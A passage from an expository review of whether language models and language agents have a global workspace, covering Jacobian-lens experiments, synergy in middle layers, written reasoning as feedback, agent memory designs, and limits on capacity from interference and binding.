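*J-Space* applies the lens to a much smaller model, the base version of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the word "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" appeared at layer 25. The logit lens did not show "spider" or "legs" until after layer 26. This single example shows that the lens can read a hidden concept in a small base model, but without an intervention it does not show that the model uses the concept.

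*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a fuller set of tests on Ouro-2.6B, an open model that passes text through the same stack of layers several times. The tests included interventions and covered both the pre-trained model and a version trained further on about 8.3 million reasoning examples.

| Measurement | Pre-trained model | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in words | 4.9 | 5.1 |
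| Injected word ranked first in the model's report | 31% | 31% |
| Width of the switch between two blended inputs | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Effect of the task on whether the text's language is active | 0.25 | 0 |

The capacity is close to Claude's, which is about six unrelated words, although the methods differ. The switch between blended inputs was fairly gradual in the pre-trained model, where a width of 0.8 would mean no sharpening at all. Both versions had the same architecture, so the sharper switch must come from the additional training.

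After that training, the language of a text was active in the J-space whatever the task. Claude may not differ in this respect, since "Spanish" was present about equally often in every task and only swaps showed which tasks used it. An intervention in Ouro also had to continue through all the remaining loops to have an effect, and ablating a content in the second loop alone changed almost nothing. Later loops may compute the content again, so an experimenter who changed only one loop could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use it.

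Lens readings seem to work across a wide range of model sizes, up to the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, though Nanda's group used only four passages for that model. The evidence that models use what the lens shows comes from fewer models and is strongest for Claude.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

A method that doesn't use output words can test whether the middle layers are special for reasons unrelated to the lens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used such a method in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), where they measured synergy, the information that several components carry only in combination.

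Suppose two components each hold a random 0 or 1, and a later result depends on whether the two values differ. Neither value alone gives any information about the result, but together they determine it completely. Information theory divides what two components *A* and *B* tell us about a result into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to *A* + unique to *B* + synergistic

In this example the whole bit of information is synergistic. If each component held a copy of the result instead, the whole bit would be redundant, and the network could lose either copy without losing the information.

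*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured pairs of attention heads, or pairs of experts in models that route tokens among experts, because a full calculation for every combination of components would be far too large. They ranked each head or expert by how synergistic, rather than redundant, its information was. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. The pattern appeared in several model families, but only after training.

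This is good evidence that training produces a distinct middle region, since the measurement doesn't select directions for their effect on words. It is weaker evidence that this region is the workspace, because the workspace layers cover more than half the depth of Sonnet 4.5 and almost any structure in the middle of the network would overlap with them. The two boundaries would have to agree in the same model to show more than a rough coincidence.

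Synergy also corresponds to only part of what a workspace does. Combining information from several sources produces synergy, but broadcast should produce redundancy, because many components then hold the same content. A synergistic middle region is therefore better evidence of integration than of broadcast. Researchers could measure synergy and redundancy in one open model and check whether the most synergistic heads write results into the J-space and whether the heads that relay those results are more redundant.

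Gurnee and colleagues cite other signs of a distinct middle region. Earlier studies found that a few heads carry a representation of the current task to later positions, at depths similar to those of the broadcast heads in Claude. Others found that the entropy of the activations, a measure of how varied they are, changes at about the same depths. These results make it unlikely that the layer boundaries come only from the lens, but they don't show whether the region has limited capacity or sends the same contents to many processes.

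### When the structure appears in training

Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a Claude base model, before its training as an assistant. They conclude that next-token prediction is enough to produce it. The tests on Ouro support this, because they included interventions on a pre-trained model.

Further training seems mainly to change what the J-space contains. In one example, a user writes that their pain has gone after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. As it processed the message, the model trained as an assistant had "safe" in its J-space for the lower dose and "dangerous" for the higher one. The base model had words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. It tended to form assessments like "safe" or "dangerous" only once the assistant's reply began, although its answers to prompts of this kind were similar to the assistant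 model's.

The assistant's training also added reactions that don't appear in the model's answers. Researchers wrote the start of the model's reply so that it chose an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in its J-space, much more so than in the base model's. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. The lens therefore showed something the model was ready to say but didn't say next.

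Nanda suggests how word prediction could lead to a shared format. Many circuits have to use the same direction for a concept such as basketball, but each training text involves only a few of those circuits, and at first any direction would work. The updates from different texts may therefore push towards different directions. Updates towards the direction for saying "basketball" reinforce one another, because the output matrix gives the whole network the same reference point, while the others tend to cancel out.

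If this is right, the first premise of the deflationary argument helps explain how a shared format develops. The network would first learn directions for future words, and its circuits would then use those directions for other purposes. The reasoning results would still need explaining, because a direction can promote a word without any other circuit reading it.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know when in pre-training the J-space appears, whether it appears gradually or abruptly, or how it changes with model size. If Nanda's account is right, the directions for output words should form before other circuits begin to share them.

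*Learning to Read Out* (2026) provides evidence about the first part of that sequence. It tracks the output matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for words, as the open models Pythia and OLMo are trained. It fits one dictionary of features to many saved versions of the matrix, then measures each feature's strength in each version. In Pythia, many features peaked between steps 16 and 128 of about 143,000. Between about steps 500 and 1,600, the matrix reorganised and many of these early features faded. The output directions therefore begin to form almost immediately, but the study doesn't test when other circuits start to use them.

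A check in the same study shows how easily the choice of saved versions can affect the apparent timing. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, about 24% of features peaked early and then faded. When the dictionary included only versions of the same model from step 256 onwards, the figure fell to 0.02%. Researchers studying the J-space over training could avoid this problem by computing a separate lens for each saved version. They could then repeat both the readings and the swaps to find out whether a concept becomes readable before the model can reason with it.

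### Why the format is verbal

Human thoughts can include images, sounds and planned movements, whereas every J-lens vector corresponds to a token. This may be a limitation of the lens, but Gurnee and colleagues also suggest two reasons why a language model's workspace might really be verbal.

A language model can act only by producing tokens. Intermediate results in a format close to its output need little translation when the model has to answer, so training may favour that format. Most of the model's input is also text, so it can use much the same format for input and output. A brain, by contrast, has to connect sensations with movements, which it represents in very different ways.

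Under the first explanation, models that generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Testing models that read images but write only text would help distinguish the two explanations. Their workspace should remain verbal if output alone determines its format, but it might become partly visual if input also matters.

To test whether an image-generating model has a visual workspace, experimenters could give it a problem that requires it to imagine a shape but answer in words, such as whether a rotated piece fits a gap. They could then replace the model's representation of the imagined shape and see whether the answer changed to match. Applying the J-lens to image tokens would not be enough, because it would produce a vector for every image token whether or not the model had a visual workspace.

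## Written reasoning and language agents as feedback loops

A language model can write down what it has worked out and then read it back, which gives it a kind of feedback that a single forward pass lacks. In the brain, the workspace sends content back to the specialised processes that produced it, and loops within the cortex and between the cortex and the thalamus keep that content active. Dehaene and Naccache consider the near absence of such loops in transformers a key difference. A transformer computes only in response to input, so it has no counterpart to the spontaneous activity of a resting brain, which changes in characteristic ways during sleep and anaesthesia.

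### Depth in place of recurrence

Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can replace a loop for a limited number of steps. A recurrent network that applies the same function *f* three times to a state *h* computes *f*(*f*(*f*(*h*))), while a network with three layers computes *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*h*))). The results are the same if the three layers are identical. But the layers can also differ, so the layered network can compute everything the recurrent one can in three steps, and more.

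Claude uses depth in this way when it works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the lens's list in successive layers. The residual stream also carries a content forward during a forward pass, so the content doesn't need a loop to persist. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that what matters may be the number of consecutive processing steps, however a system achieves them. The first third of the network, where the lens shows little, might then correspond to the recurrent processing a stimulus undergoes in the brain before a person becomes aware of it.

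This reply has two limits. The first is that a single pass has a fixed number of steps. In a 60-layer model, a workspace running from 38% to 92% of the depth would cover about 32 layers. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers won't fit into one pass, however easy each step is.

The other limit is on feedback to the sender. A visual specialist in the brain can receive a broadcast and process the same face again. In a transformer, a result from layer 40 can't return to a circuit in layer 10, so the network would have to learn a separate copy of that circuit in a later layer. Looped models such as Ouro avoid this, but their loop was built in by their designers rather than learned in training.

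### The loop through written tokens

An ordinary language model has a longer loop that runs through its own output. Each token it writes enters the first layer at the next position. If layer 40 works out "21" and the model writes it, the early layers can then process it like any other number in the text. Each written token also adds another pass through all the layers to the longest possible chain of steps. If a 60-layer model writes 100 tokens before its answer, the chain grows from 60 layers to about 6,000.

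Attention can't extend the chain in this way, because a head can read only what lower layers computed. A head in layer 10, for example, can read the outputs of the first nine layers at any earlier position, but not the output of layer 40. Information that travels by attention therefore always moves up through the network and eventually reaches the top.

| Route | What it carries | Where it can arrive |
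|---|---|---|
| From layer to layer | The whole residual stream at one position | Later layers at the same position |
| Attention | Internal states stored at earlier positions | Higher layers at later positions |
| Written tokens | One token per forward pass | The first layer at the next position, and from there every layer |

The written route is much narrower than the other two. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. A residual stream vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers takes up 80,000 bits, although much of that may not be useful. Writing also discards the alternatives. If the model gives "river" a probability of 55% and "lake" 45%, only one of them appears in the text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can extend its workspace processing indefinitely, but only by passing through this narrow channel at regular intervals. A person, by contrast, can develop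 a thought for some time without putting it into words.

When a model attends to a word it has written, it can use both the word itself and the internal states stored at that position. In He and Wu's test on Qwen, changing the internal representation of a written name changed many later answers, although the name in the text stayed the same. A written word can therefore give later positions more information than its letters contain.

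### Written steps as an external workspace

Written reasoning has some features of a workspace. Possible next tokens compete, one is selected, and every later pass through the model can use it. But a new token doesn't have to displace an old one until the text reaches the maximum length the model can handle. The text can therefore hold much more than the small workspace the theory describes, although it gains only one token at a time.

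The ablation battery provides evidence that models use the text in this way. Removing the strongest J-space contents harmed Claude's performance on school mathematics much less when Claude wrote out its working.

The design of the ablation probably contributed to this result, because it spared the model's most likely next tokens. It protected "21" when the model was about to write it, but could remove "21" when the model had to answer immediately and the number was a hidden intermediate step. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use written steps to complete a calculation when its hidden computation is damaged, but weaker evidence about how much an undamaged model relies on them. Researchers could test this by changing a written "21" to "63" and checking whether the final answer changes from 49 to 133. If the model normally also keeps a hidden copy of 21, it should follow the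 altered text more often after J-space ablation.

### Holding a content across a gap

Recurrence in the brain also keeps a content active after the stimulus has gone, which is why Dehaene and Naccache suggested the test based on trace conditioning. In the test's preliminary result, for which they give no figures, J-space ablation harmed Claude's prediction of "river" from "violin" only when other words came between the two.

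It is unclear why a transformer would need the J-space here, since an attention head at the end of the sequence can attend directly to "violin". The model might keep "violin" in the J-space throughout the intervening words, which would resemble the sustained activity in the brain. Or it might use the J-space only when it first reads "violin" or when it retrieves the word at the end. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by ablating the J-space only at the positions in between. If the model still predicted correctly, the original result would be evidence about storage or retrieval rather than about holding content over time.

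Dehaene and Naccache also propose a test that doesn't depend on distance alone. People hear sequences such as AAAAB many times. After the fourth A, the most recent sounds point to another A, while the whole pattern points to a B. The brain still makes the first kind of prediction during sleep and even coma, but the second kind seems to require consciousness. In a language model, J-space ablation should impair only the second kind.

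The loop can also run without a task. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten words at 58% of the position-layer combinations they examined. Dehaene and Naccache see a partial analogy with mind wandering, and note that J-space ablation disrupts it. However, the ablated model kept writing fluently, though in a more detached style, so the loop itself evidently doesn't depend on the J-space contents that the researchers removed.

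### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

A language agent extends the loop with a surrounding program that stores the model's output and selects what the model receives next. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that such agents come close to having a global workspace and that engineers could easily add what is missing.

Their main example is a set of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town described in text. Each agent keeps its observations, beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in one file, the memory stream. When the agent must act, the program ranks these sentences by importance, recency and relevance, and gives the highest-ranked ones to a language model. From time to time, the model also generates questions about recent events, answers them, and adds the answers to the file.

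The argument has four premises:

1. What makes something a workspace is the way it processes information, and a program can do this as well as a brain.
2. A system needs four things: modules that work in parallel, a bottleneck through which their contents compete to enter the workspace, a workspace that maintains and works on those contents, and broadcast of the results to sufficiently many modules. Both the modules and the workspace's current state must influence the competition.
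3. The Smallville agents have part of this. The memory stream holds contents, works on them and connects perception with action. But everything enters it, and it isn't clear that the agents have separate modules.
4. Changes to the surrounding program would supply the rest, without any retraining of the language model.

They conclude that conscious agents could easily be built if workspace theory is the right theory of consciousness. The second, third and fourth premises concern only how the agents work, so we can assess those premises separately from the conclusion.

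For the fourth premise, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a modified agent, which they did not build. It has one module for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. A "competition function" regularly selects 50 items that may enter a central workspace. Ten places go to the most salient perceptions. The other 40 go to the beliefs, desires and plans with the highest scores, where

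score = *a* × importance + *b* × relevance + *c* × recency

and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. The modules supply the importance ratings, while relevance depends on the agent's current situation. An old belief about a neighbour's allergy might therefore score low for most of the day and high when the agent starts to plan a dinner.

### Capacity, competition and broadcast

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that 50 items may be too many for a workspace, or that their proposed workspace might keep growing as new items arrive. They answer that a small capacity isn't essential. They argue that if a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, that person would still be conscious, and of more things. David Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, similarly suggests that a system able to share large amounts of information among its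 parts might need no special workspace.

The thought experiment is about whether the person would still be conscious. It doesn't show that the enlarged memory would still select and exclude contents as the theory's workspace does. But as a practical answer, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest ranking the 50 new items together with those already in the workspace and keeping only the best 50.

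In the first version of the design, items compete to get in but not to stay, whereas the theory requires a content to hold its place against new items. Ranking old and new items together also answers this objection, because old items must then compete with new ones to stay.

The design still has two weaknesses. Ten places are reserved for perceptions, so a perception never competes with a belief to enter the workspace. And the second premise requires influence from the workspace, which is not quite the same as relevance to the agent's situation. The design meets that requirement only if the program works out the situation from the workspace's contents. A programmer could correct both weaknesses in a few lines of code.

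Broadcast is a more serious problem. In the proposed design, the workspace can send a perception to the belief module, and it sends a new plan to the desire-and-plan module. Only actions are sure to reach both, and the workspace sends nothing back to the perception module. This is closer to sending information to selected modules than to broadcasting it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a workspace need not reach every module, since giving a conscious system one extra module that only sends information wouldn't make it unconscious. That addresses the objection about the perception module, but not the one about sending perceptions and plans to different modules.

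A programmer could send every item to all three modules, but the modules might ignore most of what they receive. This can happen even after training. One of He and Wu's network designs with a built-in workspace learned to answer questions without using its broadcast.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the objection that a network of about five neurons could nearly meet their conditions. They reply that most functional theories of consciousness face this problem, and that a further requirement, such as the ability to think, might exclude tiny networks but not language agents. The objection is weaker when the question is whether a system has a workspace, because a tiny network could have a tiny workspace.

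### Six markers of a workspace

In *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) broke the theory down into six markers and rated how well different systems satisfy them. They covered four model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek), both as bare transformers and as deployed assistants, which can include tools and memory. They also rated five agent systems, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design.

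| Marker | What it requires | Bare transformers | Four deployed assistants | Five agent systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global availability | Several processes write to a shared state and read from it | Partial | Partial in 3, weak in 1 | Strong in 5 |
| Concurrency | Processes can contribute without waiting for one another | Partial | Partial in 1, weak in 3 | Strong in 3, partial in 2 |
| Selection | A mechanism admits some contents and holds back the others | Partial | Partial in 3, weak in 1 | Strong in 4, partial in 1 |
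| Limited capacity | Admitting some contents excludes others | Weak | Weak in 4 | Strong in 3, partial in 1, weak in 1 |
| Persistence | Contents last over time, and the system revises them selectively | Absent | Partial in 2, weak in 2 | Strong in 5 |
| Goals | Goals affect what enters and which action follows | Absent | Partial in 2, weak in 2 | Strong in 3, partial in 2 |

Tait and colleagues based these ratings on published descriptions of the systems, not on experiments. They had little confidence in the first three ratings for most bare transformers, because they couldn't examine the models' internals. They also published in January 2026, six months before the J-space results, and some of the ratings now look too low. An implicit goal is enough to meet the marker for goals, and in Claude the question being asked determines whether the length of a line enters the J-space. The interference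 between a concept and a sum is also some evidence of limited capacity.

The ratings for agent systems may be too high. Tait and colleagues reserve "strong" for evidence that holds up across several kinds of test, yet they rate Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design strong on all six markers, although it existed only as a description. They also say that repeated calls to one model with different prompts don't count as concurrency unless the roles are genuinely separate. The design may not meet this condition, because it can use a single language model for everything.

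CogniPair, the other system with six strong ratings, has a more explicit bottleneck. Separate modules handle emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals, and only the most salient module broadcasts in each cycle. An experiment could test this bottleneck by letting two or three modules broadcast at once and checking whether performance changes.

### What engineers built and what training produced

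The agents' high scores show that engineers can build much of workspace theory's structure around a language model. The theory helped inspire all five systems, so, as Tait and colleagues acknowledge, the scores don't show that agents develop a workspace independently. Engineers had already begun building software based on the theory in the 1990s, with a program that scheduled university seminars by email.

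In *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026), two identical language agents took turns responding to each other, and the exchange soon stopped producing new ideas. The paper proposes adding a central broadcast hub and agents with different specialities, neither of which the loop had produced by itself.

Written reasoning is partly designed and partly learned. Engineers decided that a model's output should return as input, but they don't choose the intermediate results the model writes. In most language agents, engineers also decide which contents to store, how to rank them and which process receives them. For an agent's workspace to count as a product of training, the agent would have to learn to make at least some of these decisions.

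### Learning to use a store

Some agents do learn part of this through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the field is moving from hand-written rules for memory towards rules that agents learn. In *Mem-α* (2025), an agent reads a long series of conversations piece by piece, and after each piece it can insert, update or delete entries in a memory. Its reward depends partly on how well a separate process can later answer questions from that memory, so the agent can learn what to keep without anyone labelling the sentences worth keeping.

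A better score in such a system doesn't always mean that the agent has learned to write better memories. Memory-R1, a similar system, trains both the agent that manages the memory and the agent that answers from it. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that the improvement could then come from either. Its own method trains only the agent that writes the memory and keeps the answering agent fixed. But its reward penalizes memory growth, so some of the pressure to be selective comes from the designers rather than the task.

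In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), a fixed-size summary forces the agent to select what it remembers. The agent's experience is divided into segments, and only this short summary passes from each segment to the next. The agent replaces the whole summary every time, so it has to write out again anything it still needs, along with anything new. Training rewards only success at the task and sets no target for the summary's contents. This is a clear case of learned selection, although the designers imposed the bottleneck. Agents must learn what to replace as well as what to keep, since *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that they also need to rewrite their memories when conditions change.

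The agents in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) had more freedom to create, revise and search ordinary files while they worked, and their training rewarded only success at the task. A 4-billion-parameter model had the highest average success rate across four environments, ahead of systems with purpose-built memory tools. The researchers attribute this to a preference for file operations that the model had from earlier training. Reinforcement learning strengthened that preference and directed it towards remembering.

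These studies show that agents can learn to use a store selectively, but none shows an agent learning to use one as a global workspace. The store usually holds notes that a single policy writes for itself, or that one writer passes to one reader. That makes it a useful memory, but a global workspace also needs broadcast, in which several specialists use the same entry for different purposes.

An experiment could give several agents different information and tools, a shared file of unlimited size, and private channels between each pair, and reward them only for completing a task together. Researchers could then see whether the agents put some results in the shared file and sent others privately. To check that the agents used the shared results, researchers could replace one entry with an entry from another run, as He and Wu did with packets, and see whether several agents each combined it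 with their own information.

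## Whether abundant computing power removes the need for a limit

If the brain's workspace is small because brains are short of resources, a large neural network with plenty of resources might not need to develop a limit. It may be like a group of agents that share a file of unlimited size and never have to delete one result to make room for another.

### The scarcity argument

The argument has three premises:

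1. Brains limit the workspace because they lack what a larger one would need, such as more long connections, more energy and a second body to carry out a second plan.
2. Large language models have no such shortage. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, the hardware processes many positions in parallel, and attention heads can look back over the whole context.
3. Training produces a bottleneck only where resources are scarce.

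It would follow that training has no reason to give a large model a small workspace.

Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, reject the first premise. They argue that a brain with billions of cortical neurons can usually do only one demanding task at a time because this limit keeps tasks from interfering with one another. They cite a 1975 experiment in which people learned to repeat speech aloud while typing a text they were reading. Even after long practice, hardly anyone could type the speech while reading the text aloud. Both combinations use the ears, eyes, voice and hands, but in the second, each task requires both the sounds and the spellings of words, and the words are different for each task. A general shortage of neurons would not explain why only the second combination fails.

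The second premise is partly right, since the residual stream is wide and attention can retrieve earlier results. But parallel hardware doesn't widen the stream at any one position, and being able to retrieve an item doesn't guarantee the model will use it correctly.

The third premise is the weakest, because a limit could develop without saving any resources. It could be a side effect of something else that training favours, such as a shared format.

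### Four sources of a limit

The scarcity argument treats all limits as shortages of hardware, but there are at least four possible causes.

| Cause | Why it limits the workspace | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce hardware | Connections and activity take up space and energy | Removes the limit |
| Interference | Contents overlap, or two tasks need the same representation for different purposes | Extra width reduces accidental overlap but doesn't resolve conflicts between tasks |
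| Binding | A list of features doesn't record which feature belongs to which object | Helps if the network learns separate codes or takes more steps |
| Choosing one action | A body can make only one movement at a time, and a text can continue in only one way | Allows more copies to run, but each copy still has to choose |

Many considerations can bear on a single choice, so the need to choose one action doesn't imply an equally tight limit on a workspace's contents. A language model doesn't even have to choose within a forward pass, because the surrounding program picks the token afterwards.

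### How much interference a wide stream allows

A simple calculation shows how many contents could fit in a wide stream before they became hard to tell apart. Suppose that each active content is a vector of length 1 in a random direction in a stream with *d* dimensions. If the stream holds a content *u* and *k* others, the activation is

*h* = *u* + *f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ.

A component that looks for *u* can take the inner product

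*u* · *h* = 1 + *u* · *f*₁ + … + *u* · *f*ₖ.

Without interference, this would be 1 when *u* is present and 0 when it is absent. Each of the other terms is as likely to be positive as negative and has a typical size of 1/√*d*. They partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum is about √(*k*/*d*). For a stream with 10,000 dimensions, this gives the following noise levels.

| Other active contents | Typical noise |
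|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 |

Suppose the component counts a content as present when the inner product is above 0.5. With 25 other contents active, false alarms would almost never happen, because they would require noise ten times its typical size. With 2,500, about 16% of absent contents would pass the threshold. Even if the network checked 100,000 candidates at once, it would take about 140 active contents to produce one false alarm on average.

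The rest of the stream also adds noise, since the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. If 25 equally strong contents made up exactly a tenth, the remainder would add as much noise as another 225 contents, bringing the total to about 0.16. Doubling the J-space to 50 contents would raise the total only to about 0.17, so keeping the J-space small would do little to reduce this kind of interference.

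This is an idealisation, because training doesn't choose directions at random. It can push apart the directions of contents that often occur together, and the network's nonlinear components can filter out small noise. Both would increase capacity. Dehaene and Naccache note that sparse concepts can share dimensions without interfering. But related contents may overlap in ways that don't cancel. If the directions for ten other animals were active and each overlapped with "wolf" by 0.1, together they would add 1 to the reading for "wolf", as much as "wolf" itself would.

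The calculation shows that width alone doesn't force a limit near 25. In this idealised case, doubling the width doubles the number of contents at the same noise level, but the calculation doesn't give the capacity of a real model.

### Shared representations and simultaneous tasks

A wider stream can separate contents that overlap by accident, but it doesn't help when two tasks need the same representation for different purposes. In an example from Musslick and colleagues, the word "green" appears in red ink. A network must be able to say the ink colour, say the word, press a button for the ink colour, or press a button for the word. It could do all four tasks with one internal representation of the colour and one of the word, each connected to both speech and the hand. If it then tried to say the colour and press the button for the word at the same time, both representations would send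 signals to both outputs, so speech and the hand would each receive "red" and "green".

Separate internal representations for the four tasks would prevent this, but with two colours and two words, the network would need eight internal units instead of four and sixteen connections instead of eight. It could also take longer to learn, because what it learned about colours for speaking wouldn't help it press buttons.

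Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, simulated this trade-off. Their networks had 45 stimulus units, nine task units, 100 hidden units and three groups of five output units. Each of the nine tasks used five stimulus units to select one unit in an output group. The researchers varied how many stimulus units the tasks shared, from none to all five. At each level, they trained 100 networks on one task at a time, then tested them on two tasks at once. When tasks shared more stimulus units, the networks learned more similar representations for them and performed two together less accurately.

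In a second experiment, the researchers changed the networks' starting weights. When tasks used the same stimulus units, networks that began with similar representations for those tasks learned faster but did worse at performing two at once. When tasks had less in common, sharing representations sped up learning less but still interfered with doing the tasks together.

For a simplified network, they could work out the trade-off exactly. If there are *M* kinds of input and *M* kinds of response, and the network can do up to *Q* tasks at once, the learning time *t* follows

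*t*² ∝ *Q*/*M*.

A network that can do four tasks at once therefore takes twice as long to learn as a network that can do only one, and a network that can do sixteen takes four times as long.

Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, found the same trade-off in a deeper network controlling a simulated drone over an ocean. The network received a camera image and a GPS position, and could use either one to identify an object or locate it in the picture. When the researchers made the tasks share more hidden units, the network learned faster but made more errors when doing two tasks at once. When they let the network learn which units to share, training it more often on simultaneous tasks made the representations more separate and slowed learning.

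So the capacity of the drone network depended on what its training required, even though its size stayed the same. Ravi and colleagues also tested an agent that chose between the two kinds of training. The agent less often chose to train on one task at a time when doing tasks in sequence carried a larger penalty.

This work suggests why networks with abundant hardware could still have a limit. If a shared format helps a language model reuse results and learn from fewer examples, it could also make simultaneous operations difficult. However, the experiments measure the number of tasks performed at once, not the number of contents in a workspace. A workspace could hold many concepts while the network carries out a single operation on them.

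The earlier results from Claude fit this distinction fairly well, since two concepts hardly interfered with each other but a concept and a calculation did interfere. A closer test would compare doing two calculations at once with doing a calculation and a rhyme at once. If shared representations cause the interference, the two calculations should disrupt each other more than the calculation and the rhyme do.

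### Whether a larger network avoids the conflict

We might expect a large network to have many tasks that don't conflict. Petri, Musslick and colleagues studied this in *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, using a graph in which each point is a task and a line joins any two that would interfere. A set of tasks can run together only if no line joins any two of them. In tests with 400 small trained networks, accuracy dropped once the number of simultaneous tasks exceeded the maximum predicted from the graph.

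That maximum can grow in proportion to the network's size, but the tasks a situation calls for will rarely be the ones that happen to be compatible. If a fraction *c* of all pairs of tasks conflict, and the conflicts are spread evenly, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tasks can all run together is roughly

(1 − *c*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2),

because there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If 10% of pairs conflict, two tasks are compatible 90% of the time, five tasks about 35% of the time, and ten tasks less than 1% of the time. The network's size doesn't appear in the formula.

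The result assumes that the fraction of conflicts stays the same as the network grows. A wider network could reduce that fraction by giving more tasks their own representations, but it would lose some of the learning benefit of sharing them. For a graph of a given size, more tasks can also run at once if conflicts are sparse and concentrated on a few tasks than if they are dense and evenly spread.

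Running several copies of the network also avoids the conflict, as Ravi and colleagues point out, but takes more memory and computation. Developers already run many copies of language models at once. This gets more work done, but it doesn't enlarge any one copy's workspace, and some process still has to combine their results.

### Binding features to objects

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A workspace that only listed "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" could not tell the two pictures apart. A separate direction for each combination would fix this, but ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes would need 1,000 directions instead of 30. A wide stream has room for 1,000 directions, but the network would have to learn each combination, including many that hardly occur in its training data.

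In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) found that models of the time had serious trouble with binding. The researchers asked GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 whether a picture contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts. The models were right about 90% of the time with five objects, but did much worse as the number rose towards 50. They were perfect at finding a green circle among red circles, however many there were, so the number of objects alone doesn't explain the failures.

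The models' counting became unreliable beyond about five objects. They counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects with similar representations.

Later models do much better at search. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini performed at chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. GPT-5.5 seemed to do this partly by taking more steps. When the target was present, it used about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter, but extra letters added almost no tokens when colour alone identified the target.

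Claude Opus 4.8 usually didn't need those steps. When it had to find a T among Ls of the same colour, it used three or four tokens per picture and answered correctly at every display size. This is evidence that capable models can do a demanding search without writing it out. But we can't infer from this how much one token position can hold, because a picture occupies many positions, which the model can process in parallel.

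Counting ability now varies widely between models. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured the largest number of dots that each model could count with 80% accuracy, which was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, and about 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Objects in photographs were harder to count, and even the strongest models gave the exact number only about 20% of the time when there were 61 to 80 objects.

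Extra reasoning explains only part of this variation. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, rising to 3,146 for 150 dots, but Grok 4.20 used 1,894 and had the shortest range. Some remaining errors come from misreading the picture rather than losing track of the count. In *SPHINX* (2025), GPT-5 got 76% of shape-counting problems right, compared with 55% for people, who had to work without notes. In one of its errors, GPT-5 misread a figure with four rows as having five, then reasoned correctly from there.

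### Solving binding with more steps

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of binding errors inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model represented objects mostly through reusable features such as colour and shape, rather than a separate code for each combination. When it searched for an object, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared one feature with the target. The reusable features that help a model understand new combinations can therefore also cause it to confuse one combination with another.

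Haputhanthri and colleagues then studied Molmo-7B, a model trained to write each object's coordinates before giving a count. Its attention moved from object to object as it wrote, although nobody had trained the attention directly. When the researchers replaced one object's attention pattern with another's, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates. Training other models to point in this way eliminated their binding errors on the tasks tested and helped them handle new kinds of scenes.

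More computing power can ease a limit on binding if the model uses it for additional steps. The model then handles a few objects at a time, so it works within the limit instead of removing it. Models can also keep objects apart in other ways. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models use spatial indices, which act like labels for locations regardless of what object is there, and that binding errors arise when these mechanisms fail.

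Similarity between inputs may limit capacity more generally. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) derives a trade-off between treating similar inputs alike, which helps a system generalise, and telling them apart. The theory predicts that if a system can distinguish meanings only to a finite degree, its capacity to process *n* inputs together falls as 1/*n*. The same trade-off appeared in a small network, an image-recognition network and vision-language models. A wider network would still face this trade-off unless the extra width also allowed finer distinctions.

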